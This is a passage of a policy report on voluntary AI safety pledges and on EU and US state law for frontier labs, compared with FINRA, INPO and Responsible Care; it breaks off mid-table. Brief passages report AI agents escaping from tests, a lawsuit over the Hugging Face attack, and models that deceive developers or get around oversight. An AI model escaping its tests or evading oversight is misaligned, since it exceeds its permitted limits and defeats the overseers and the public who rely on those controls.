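The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. This could help outsiders compare models, although each signatory would presumably decide which findings were sensitive. The commitment on incidents is weaker, because the signatories only "recognize the value" of better reporting arrangements and of exploring whether a new cooperation mechanism would help. They could meet this commitment by doing no more than discussing the idea.

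The declaration also commits governments to less than ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reported. The article said policymakers had committed to clarifying who is responsible when AI causes large-scale harm, but in the text they only "recognize the need" for laws that do so. The declaration sets no deadlines, and the Canadian news site BetaKit observed that it was not yet clear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

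### Who signed which text

The list of signatories to the Paris text changed almost immediately. The Canadian prime minister's office first named six countries, ten companies and four civil-society organisations, according to NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026). Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) gives the same numbers of countries and companies. The Dutch government's list of 10 November has nine countries and nine companies. It adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI, for unclear reasons. The declaration remains open to new signatories.

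The table below uses the Dutch list and shows how companies' choices in 2026 compare with their earlier ones.

| 2026 texts signed | Had signed both earlier texts | Had signed only the 2023 text | Had signed only the Seoul text | Had signed neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Anthropic, OpenAI | None | None | None |
| Accord only | Google, Meta, Nvidia | None | xAI | None |
| Paris only | Cohere, Microsoft | None | Mistral AI | Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Hugging Face, Synthesia |
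| Neither | Amazon, IBM, Inflection | Adobe, Apple, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | 01.AI, G42, Magic, MiniMax, Naver, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | Not applicable |

Of the 26 companies that signed at least one of the earlier texts, 17 signed neither of the 2026 texts. Some of these absences matter little, because companies such as Adobe and Salesforce mostly build products for other businesses and were never among the leading developers of frontier models. Some companies may also have had no chance to sign the accord, since the White House chose whom to invite, but Amazon attended and did not sign.

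The absence of Chinese companies is more serious. Zhipu (now called Z.ai) signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, but no Chinese developer signed either text in 2026. Zhipu's recent models score not far below the best American ones on some measures. If these pledges made Western labs more cautious, Chinese labs would not have promised that year to do the same.

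Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed in Washington but not in Paris. They don't necessarily reject the ideas in the Paris text, and Google and Meta already publish safety frameworks. But a company that disliked government oversight would have good reason to prefer the Washington accord. The United States did not sign in Paris either, though its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions there.

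### Are the pledges worth having?

Supporters of the 2023 commitments mostly saw them as a beginning. The Center for AI Safety's *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety* strongly supported them and argued that companies could become more accountable while staying competitive. In CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre called them a valuable first step but said they "must lead towards future binding regulations".

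Defenders also say that voluntary pledges can move faster than legislation and let companies try different methods while the science is still uncertain. Companies can use the same arrangements in several countries instead of following separate rules in each. In a post quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the accord "should give people more confidence" that each lab's technology will do what its developers intend.

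Critics object that a pledge can reassure the public before a company has done anything, and that people may then put less pressure on legislators to act. Wang and colleagues warn that public commitments can create an illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing. Stanciuc reported that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris text "lacks teeth". The text sets no shared limits on how much risk a model may pose.

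The record partly supports both sides. Twelve of the 20 Seoul signatories had published a framework by the end of 2025, which outsiders could read and criticize. Without the summit deadline, some companies might never have written one. But six had published nothing ten months after the deadline, and Google's critics had nowhere to take their complaint. The pledges seem to work best when they require something easy and visible by a fixed date. The pledges are much weaker evidence that a company would hold back a profitable model.

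Much therefore depends on what governments do next. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments "an important bridge to government action". California and the European Union have since made some similar promises legally enforceable, but three years later the White House was collecting voluntary signatures again.

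## Voluntary promises with legal consequences in the EU and the United States

A company that signs the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice mostly promises to carry out duties it already has under the AI Act, an EU law that covers anyone who supplies a general-purpose model in Europe. California, New York and Illinois instead require large labs to publish safety frameworks, and the state can seek penalties from a lab that does not follow its own framework.

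### What the AI Act requires of every provider

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document certain information for regulators and for companies that build on the model. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The law firm Bristows notes that the summary must follow an official template, whether or not the provider signs the Code.

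Article 55 of the Act also requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, reduce risks of large-scale harm, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The risks include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

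Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, says these companies must also have external experts test a very capable model and must monitor it once it is on the market (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). The Paris declaration's promise on outside evaluation was much looser.

The Act leaves many details open, such as how many days "undue delay" means and what a good risk assessment contains. Independent experts wrote the Code to fill in such details, and the European Commission published it in July 2025.

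### How a company uses the Code

Signing works roughly as follows:

1. A senior executive signs a form and sends it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. There is no deadline.
2. The company follows the Code's chapters on transparency and copyright. If it has one of the most advanced models, it also follows the chapter on safety and security.
3. When the AI Office asks how the company complies with the Act, the company can point to what it has done under the Code.
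4. The AI Office concentrates on checking whether the company is keeping to the Code.

The transparency chapter requires signatories to document each model in detail on a standard form, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Artificial Intelligence Office publishes the final version of the GPAI code*. The safety chapter is much more demanding. A signatory must write a safety framework, give the AI Office a report on each model's risks, and report incidents by fixed deadlines, such as five days for the first report of a serious cybersecurity breach.

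In return the company gets less paperwork and a better idea of what the regulator will accept. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also said that the AI Office would not necessarily treat a signatory as having broken its commitments if the signatory needed time at the start to put a measure in place.

The Code creates no new legal duties, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*. A signatory that ignored one of its measures would therefore not break the law for that reason alone. But it would lose its easiest way to prove compliance with the AI Act, and the same conduct might well breach the Act.

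A company that doesn't sign the Code has to show compliance by other adequate means. It must report its measures to the AI Office and explain why they are enough, for instance with a gap analysis that compares them with those in the Code. The Commission warns that it may ask such companies for information more often, and for access to their models, because it will know less about how they work.

### Who signed and who refused

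In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code:

- **Members of the Frontier Model Forum:** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.
- **Other companies that later signed the Paris declaration:** Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn and Mistral AI.
- **Others:** AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Bria AI, Dweve, Fastweb, IBM, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER.

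The first list, in August 2025, had about 26 names (Kroet, 2025). It is unclear why the number fell. Nvidia and the leading Chinese developers are missing.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said in 2025 that other parts of the Code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far. It still has to obey the Act's rules on transparency and copyright, but it must prove by other means that it does so.

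Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. The second complaint is hard to reconcile with the Code's status as guidance, since Meta can comply with the Act in other ways. But Kaplan had a point, because the Commission suggests that companies that don't sign compare their measures with the Code. They may still spend a lot of time explaining why their measures differ.

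Meta has signed the Seoul commitments and every voluntary American text it was offered. Unlike those texts, the Code is one a regulator would use to judge Meta's compliance with a law.

### What happens when a signatory withdraws

A signatory may withdraw from the Code at any time. If a lab withdrew and someone later broke into its systems and stole an advanced model, its promise to report the breach within five days would no longer apply. It would still have to report without undue delay, and the AI Office could seek a fine if the lab waited too long. The two might disagree about what counts as too long, and the AI Office would probably start from the Code's five days.

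The lab would also have to explain all its other measures afresh. Withdrawing from the Code would therefore mean more work and more questions from the regulator, while the lab's legal duties would remain. It would have to stop supplying its models in the EU to escape them. The main difference from the White House accord is that a company that abandoned the accord would not be subject to a similar federal law.

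Withdrawal still matters where the Act is vague. The lab could replace a specific measure in the Code with a weaker one and argue that it is adequate. The AI Office would then need time and expertise to find the flaw.

Something similar could happen without anyone withdrawing. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any new version. A company that found the new version too strict could presumably decline to sign it.

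### What the Commission has done with its powers

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Until then, it depended on companies' goodwill. In May 2026 OpenAI, which had signed the Code, offered the Commission access to a cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. Anthropic, also a signatory, had met the Commission four or five times about its Mythos model, but they had not yet discussed access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

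Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order a company to fix a problem, and impose fines of up to 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In extreme cases the Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn or recalled, a spokesman said in September (etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026)). Enforcement begins in 2027 for models that were on the market before August 2025.

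The AI Office first used these powers on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of formal requests for information. The first went to some of the leading developers and concerned security, outside testing and monitoring. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks. A company can face a fine for an incorrect or misleading answer, and the AI Office may evaluate the model itself if the information is insufficient.

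On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many times their agents had escaped from tests and which of these incidents had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

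She described a formal investigation as a possible next step. The Commission has therefore used the mildest of its powers. It is too early to say whether it would take a popular model off the market, but it has begun to prepare. It added 38 people to the AI Office, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, and is building secure facilities for testing models.

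### California's SB 53

The United States has no federal law of this kind. Several bipartisan bills in Congress would require audits and incident reports, but none had passed by late November 2026, as Tam notes. California acted first with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026.

The law covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's figure. Its heaviest duties apply only to large developers, which are those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer has to publish a framework that explains how it:

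- sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and tests whether a model has reached them;
- reduces the risks before release, and uses outsiders to assess them;
- protects the weights of unreleased models;
- responds to serious incidents;
- manages the risks of models that only its own staff use.

Catastrophic risk here means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

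The developer must then follow its framework. If it promised to test whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons and skipped the test, the state attorney general could sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million. The law also prohibits large developers from making false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

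Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. These incidents include thefts of model weights and losses of control that lead to death or injury, as well as cases in which a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An agent that broke into a company's servers and hurt nobody might not qualify. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymised annual report on incidents, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

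SB 53 leaves the most important choices to the lab, including how dangerous a model may become and which test result should delay a release. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) rated the law as only partially or vaguely aligned with ten principles of AI governance.

A lab can also change its framework, but it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of a material change. In principle, a lab could remove the biological test on Monday, release an untested model on Tuesday and tell the public three weeks later. The framework is binding in that breaking it can lead to a penalty, but the lab can still rewrite much of it alone. Having to justify the changes publicly might embarrass the lab.

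The $1 million penalty is only 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that qualifies as a large developer, compared with 3% in the EU. A lab that stood to earn far more from an early release might treat the penalty as a business expense, unless the state could show many violations.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois passed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in July 2026, and part of it takes effect on the same day as New York's law, with the rest following a year later. Both laws use California's definitions and most of its duties, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls a common template. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) sets out the main differences.

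| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for registration; 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Report of a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Report if danger is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
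| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The audit is the most important addition. Under the White House accord, an auditor checks whether a company's controls work as intended. In Illinois the auditor will judge whether the company has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. The report must describe any material departure, give the reason for it and recommend improvements. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees this as a move from documenting safety procedures to proving that they work.

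Illinois lets a lab choose and pay its auditor, but the payment may not depend on the audit's result. Neither the lab nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The company Faculty could face questions under this rule because its parent company has business ties with Anthropic. A nonprofit such as METR would have less trouble. The law firm Latham & Watkins expects qualified auditors to be scarce at first, because financial auditors may know too little about AI safety and safety researchers may never have done a formal audit.

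The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the lab may stop it from taking notes or copying anything. Some restrictions make sense for information about weapons or security flaws. If a lab used them for everything, the auditor would struggle to check its own conclusions later.

Congress or the courts could override these state laws. In 2025 President Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state laws on AI safety (CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*), and Congress considered a moratorium on such laws but did not pass it. Illinois has planned for the possibility of an equivalent federal standard, which developers could follow instead of the state's rules.

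### Protection for staff who report

An attorney general can act on a lab's breach of its framework only after learning of it, so California and Illinois forbid labs to punish certain employees who tell the authorities about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

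The law firm Skadden advised labs in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) that they might have to revise their employment agreements, whose confidentiality terms are usually what stops staff from sharing evidence. Although a lab can rewrite its policy on raising concerns, it can't use a contract to cancel the legal protections for staff who raise them.

However, these whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who found a hidden report would have to rely on more general employment law. California's provision also covers only reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, so an employee who took evidence to a journalist or an outside evaluator would apparently not be protected.

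Connecticut has passed a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. The European Commission has set up a tool that lets workers alert the AI Office confidentially. This could help with the gap in knowledge that Virkkunen complained about, because staff may know of incidents that a company left out of its reports.

### When a broken promise counts as deception

Federal and state authorities in the United States can hold a company to its statements without a special AI law. The Federal Trade Commission can act under federal law against a statement that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and the state's attorney general can enforce it in court.

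California Attorney General Rob Bonta is now testing this approach in a lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that OpenAI assured the public it ran experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight. It alleges that these statements were misleading because OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. OpenAI says it has been open about the problem and has strengthened its safeguards, and no court has ruled.

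Assurances in a blog post might be enough for this claim, since they don't have to appear in a safety framework. Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the alleged misconduct, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Such an order could cost OpenAI much more than a penalty under SB 53.

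The civil penalties are harder to predict because courts have some freedom in how they count violations. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Suppose the court found that a blog post read by a million people was misleading. The two named defendants would owe $5,000 between them if the court counted the post as one violation, and $5 billion if it counted each reader as a separate violation. The actual penalty could be anywhere between those amounts.

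Deception law has several weaknesses as a way of enforcing safety promises:

- The statement has to be specific enough to be false. A company that says it takes safety seriously has told the public almost nothing that a court could check.
- It does little against a company that openly withdraws a promise first.
- The case usually comes after the harm, since a regulator needs evidence that conduct and words differed.
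- Public officials decide whether to sue, and a federal commission under a president who dislikes AI rules may have little appetite for it.

Private groups can sue too, but California law generally requires them to show they lost money or property. In November 2026 four organisations, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies under the same law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own warnings. It quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and argues that the companies know they can't control what they are building.

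This use of the law is awkward because Bonta accuses a company of sounding too reassuring, while the private groups use frank statements about danger as evidence against the people who made them. If the private groups succeed, cautious lawyers might advise executives to say less about risk in public, and everyone else would know less about it.

### Do enforceable promises make companies promise less?

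The same worry applies to safety frameworks. If a state can punish a lab for breaking its framework, the lab has a reason to leave out anything it might not manage to do. A careful lab with a detailed framework could face more legal risk than a careless one whose framework is short and vague.

OpenAI provides the best evidence for this. Its Preparedness Framework, which it did not write for regulators, contains a stopping rule. Not For Private Gain noted that the document OpenAI wrote to comply with Californian and European rules omits this more ambitious commitment.

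Anthropic also has two documents. In December 2025 it published a framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate voluntary policy. In February 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, it dropped the voluntary policy's promise to pause. Anthropic gave reasons other than the law, mainly competition from other labs. Its legal commitments were also already in the separate framework, so SB 53 gave it less cause to shorten the voluntary policy. Although the timing looks suspicious, Anthropic might have dropped the promise even without the law.

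Both labs put what the statute asks for in one document and anything further in another, which seems to limit their legal risk while letting them keep ambitious language. But a lab's boldest promises may then be the hardest to enforce, which is a problem for the public. SB 53's ban on misleading statements, or general deception law, might still apply if a lab claimed to be keeping a voluntary promise that it had broken.

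Meta's choices suggest the same thing as OpenAI's. Meta signed pledges that nobody enforces but refused to sign the Code. However, five of the Frontier Model Forum's six members did sign the Code, so legal consequences don't always deter companies. Those five apparently decided that easier dealings with the regulator outweighed the legal consequences.

Defenders of these laws reply that a statute sets a minimum. Before SB 53, a lab could choose not to publish a framework, and six signatories of the Seoul commitments still hadn't published one ten months after their deadline. A large developer in California now has to publish a framework that covers every subject on the state's list, even if its lawyers' caution leads it to promise less than before.

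The floor may also apply to OpenAI's internal models, which Not For Private Gain found mostly missing from the compliance document. California's list includes the risks of internal use, and so does the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, which specifically mentions models that get around oversight. If the group's description is accurate, an attorney general could ask whether the document is detailed enough. Nobody has yet tested how much detail the law requires.

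American law does very little to require labs to hold back dangerous models. None of the three states sets a level of danger at which a lab must do so. New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that barred the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended act dropped the ban and moved closer to California's approach.

Legislators could also reward labs for promising more. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February 2026, would have shielded a developer from liability for critical harms it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could also have qualified by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety requirements. This kind of protection gives labs a reason to write a protocol, but if publication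 is enough to qualify, a weak protocol would protect a lab as well as a strong one.

A lab that wants to promise as little as possible gains more by doing so in California than in the EU. If a lab gave the AI Office a weak framework, the office could reject its measures as inadequate under the AI Act and order better ones. California's attorney general can check that a framework covers the required subjects and that the lab follows it, but has no comparable power under SB 53 to demand a stricter threshold.

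## Self-regulation in brokerage, nuclear power and chemicals

State laws on frontier AI are too new to show whether they make labs more careful. Three other American industries have regulated themselves for decades, so courts and researchers have had much more evidence to examine. Stockbrokers belong to FINRA, companies that run nuclear power plants belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and many large chemical manufacturers take part in the Responsible Care programme.

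The three schemes differ most in what a member loses if it fails to meet its obligations or leaves. FINRA can put a broker out of business. A nuclear operator outside INPO would probably struggle to get insurance. In the 1990s, a chemical company that dropped Responsible Care would have lost its trade association membership but could have kept making chemicals.

### Why brokers have to join FINRA

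Brokers' self-regulation began as a private arrangement in 1791, when a group of New York traders agreed to follow 14 rules and not to deal with any participant who broke them. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, recounts this history in *Alpine Securities Corporation v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc* (2024), a ruling on FINRA's powers.

Congress created the SEC in 1934, after the stock market crash. In 1938 it let associations of brokers register with the agency and discipline their own members. Brokers could still answer directly to the SEC without joining an association until 1983, when Congress required them to join unless the SEC exempted them. FINRA's *Brief in Opposition* (2025) explains that Congress wanted to avoid paying for the extra staff the SEC would have needed to supervise brokers as closely as their association did.

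### How FINRA makes rules and punishes members

FINRA writes its own rules, but the SEC has to approve each change and can add to or delete from them. Some rules are broad, such as the duty to "observe high standards of commercial honor", while others include a number, such as the 5% above which FINRA generally considers a commission unreasonable.

A disciplinary case can go through four stages:

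1. A FINRA panel hears the evidence and decides on a penalty.
2. The member can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council.
3. The member can then appeal to the SEC, which considers the case afresh.
4. A federal appeals court can review the SEC's decision.

These stages protect members from unfair treatment, but they can take years. In August 2019, FINRA brought a case against Alpine Securities, a broker that had replaced a $100 annual account fee with a fee of $5,000 a month. A panel ordered Alpine's expulsion in March 2022, and the council ordered it again in March 2025 but left time for the SEC to review the case. Alpine was still a member more than five years after the complaint. FINRA alleged that Alpine had meanwhile committed more than 35,000 violations of an order to stop charging excessive fees. The appeals court did not rule on whether the allegations were true.

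FINRA can't subpoena uncooperative witnesses or sue a member to collect a fine. It depends mostly on brokers' need to remain members.

FINRA imposed $74.2 million in fines in 2025, according to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*. This is a modest sum, about $23,000 per member firm. FINRA assumes in its operating budget that it will collect no fines, and it can spend the money only on certain purposes, such as better inspection systems and investor education, so it has less reason to fine firms for the income.

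The SEC examines FINRA's budget, governance and regulatory work. If FINRA fails to discipline its members properly, the SEC can restrict FINRA's activities or revoke its status. FINRA's board includes people from member firms, but a majority must come from outside the industry.

### What FINRA's record shows

FINRA oversaw about 3,200 firms and 630,000 people in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). The table combines results from that report with earlier figures from FINRA's *Key Statistics*.

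| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms expelled | 2 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Firms suspended | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| People barred | 246 | 269 | 227 | 178 | 182 | 187 |
| People suspended | 375 | 386 | 328 | 257 | 354 | 235 |
| Compensation ordered for customers | $25.2m | $47.0m | $26.2m | $7.5m | $24.0m | $17.1m |

FINRA expelled only 20 firms in six years. Most firms may obey the rules because they fear expulsion, or FINRA may be reluctant to expel them, and we can't tell which from this number. But FINRA also bars or suspends hundreds of people a year, so it does punish misconduct without closing the firm.

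FINRA took 431 disciplinary actions in 2025, down 22% from 552 a year earlier, according to a count by the law firm Eversheds Sutherland reported by ThinkAdvisor (2026). Total fines rose on the firm's count, but the number of fines of at least $1 million fell from 15 to 10, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026). FINRA also approved $150 million in rebates to its members in 2025, about twice what it imposed in fines. The rebates aren't evidence of leniency, because high trading volumes had increased FINRA's income, but they show that it is also a membership organisation.

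Executives of small brokers complain that FINRA targets them because they lack the money and influence to fight back, according to InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA’s ire* (2026).

The main legal criticism is that a private company exercises government power. In an early ruling in Alpine's case, Judge Walker (2023) argued that only the president and people acting under him may exercise executive power, and that FINRA enforces federal securities law. In 2024, Walker's two colleagues thought that later review by the SEC was usually enough, but they made an exception for expulsion because a broker could go out of business before the SEC had considered its case (Carlton Fields, *Piecing Alpine Together*).

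The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025, which left FINRA's structure intact but open to future challenges, according to Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025). FINRA then proposed delaying severe penalties of this kind until the SEC has finished its review or the member has given up its right to one (FindKnowDo's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Challenge to FINRA Powers*). Under this proposal, a government agency could review the penalty that gives FINRA most of its power before it takes effect.

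### How INPO inspects nuclear plants

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania alarmed utilities that had nothing to do with the plant. Though no law required them to, they created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which had an annual budget of $11 million, according to Reason's *Insuring Nuclear Safety*.

INPO reviews each American reactor about every two years. Its teams combine its own staff with experts from other power companies, who take useful techniques back to their own plants. About 13,000 experts had taken part when Jim Ellis, then INPO's chief executive, described the system in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. A consultant said in E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that the reviews go well beyond those of the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

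INPO gives plants numerical grades and keeps its reports confidential. It relies on embarrassment among a small group of chief executives, who personally receive the results for their own plants. They must also attend a meeting where INPO discusses its evaluations, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). One power company's chairman told the publication that he was always clear about what was happening at his two nuclear reactors, but less clear about two of his coal-fired units.

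If a plant doesn't improve, INPO can take the matter to the company's board. Slides published by the think tank CSIS list executive changes and a shutdown among the possible results. Some members challenged INPO during its first five years, and a review by senior executives gave it more authority.

A poor grade can also raise what a company pays for insurance. The blogger Devanney argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He opposes the NRC, so his comparisons of it with INPO need some caution, but the link between grades and insurance also appears in the CSIS slides and in a presentation by Ellis.

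### Hostages of each other

The utilities had good reason to accept all this. Joseph Rees argued in *Hostages of Each Other* that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all the operators. A well-run company therefore had to care about the worst-run plant in the country. The Price-Anderson Act, the federal law that governs compensation for nuclear accidents, strengthened this connection by making the operators effectively insure one another.

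The private warnings of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had much more force because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could act on them. INPO has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC then inspected for itself and in one case ordered a shutdown. Rees called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". A company can usually keep its problems private if it cooperates with INPO, but it risks losing the right to run its reactor if it refuses.

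The agency's threat to act works only if it is free to carry it out. Participants in a Columbia University discussion considered how the NRC's chairman might have to negotiate with the White House to settle a disagreement (Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator*).

Wolak and Taylor, who compared risk regulation in nuclear power and finance, count INPO among the reasons for the nuclear industry's relative success. How much credit INPO deserves is hard to determine because the NRC regulated the same plants at the same time. Much of the praise also comes from people who ran INPO or its member companies, and confidentiality prevents outsiders from checking whether its grades predicted which plants would have trouble.

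### Responsible Care before outside checks

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the American public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. The Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care in 1989 and made participation a condition of membership. This fits Nash's finding that trade associations impose environmental codes in industries that people see as unsafe, untrustworthy or unable to control themselves.

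The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices. They specified the procedures companies should have but set no target for emissions. The pollution code, for example, required continuing reductions in waste without specifying their size. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

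Companies assessed their own progress each year, and their chief executives signed the results. The association's policy was to remove members that persistently ignored the programme, but it had not removed any by the time of the study in 2000. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

Supporters thought it could work anyway, because companies would shame laggards, adopt new values and learn from one another. Sceptics expected free riders to join for the reputation and do little. Cunningham had already identified this kind of problem in *Policing Pollution* (1994), and King and Lenox set out to measure it.

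### What King and Lenox found

Their sample covered 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the companies took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The researchers measured performance in three steps:

1. They added up each factory's reported releases of 246 chemicals and weighted them by toxicity. A pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol.
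2. They estimated what a factory of that size and type would normally emit in that year. Its score was E − E*, where E is its actual weighted emissions and E* is the estimate, put on a standard scale. A positive score meant that the factory was dirtier than its peers.
3. They averaged the scores of each company's factories, giving more weight to large ones, and tracked how the average changed from year to year.

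Companies that joined tended to be dirtier than others in the same line of business. In the basic comparison, members also improved more slowly than non-members, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for each company's fixed characteristics. This stricter test relied on companies that joined or left during the period, so it was based on less evidence.

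King and Lenox concluded that Responsible Care had probably not made its members improve faster than other companies, but they were cautious about saying it had slowed members down. Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly 50%. Other companies began to improve faster after 1990, while members continued at about the same pace as before. King and Lenox suggested that the programme may have helped indirectly by drawing attention to companies outside it.

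The study has some weaknesses. Members might have reported their emissions more honestly than non-members and therefore looked dirtier. The statistical models explained little of the variation between companies, and emissions data can't show whether members had become better at preventing accidents.

### What changed afterwards

By 2002 the association, now called the American Chemistry Council, had replaced the codes with a common management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). It later also required outside auditors to certify members' management systems. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King cites a federal report that gave his research with Lenox some credit for improving the association's self-regulation programme.

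Economists later compared Responsible Care members' plants with similar plants outside the programme for the years up to 2001. They found more toxic air pollution at members' plants but fewer accidents. The programme may therefore have worked better against accidents, the danger that inspired it, than against routine pollution. But these data also predate compulsory certification, so they can't show whether outside auditors solved the problem.

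### Which conditions AI companies meet

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to model their planned standards body on FINRA. The table compares the conditions they would face with those in brokerage, nuclear power and chemicals.

| | Brokers | Nuclear power | Chemicals in the 1990s | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
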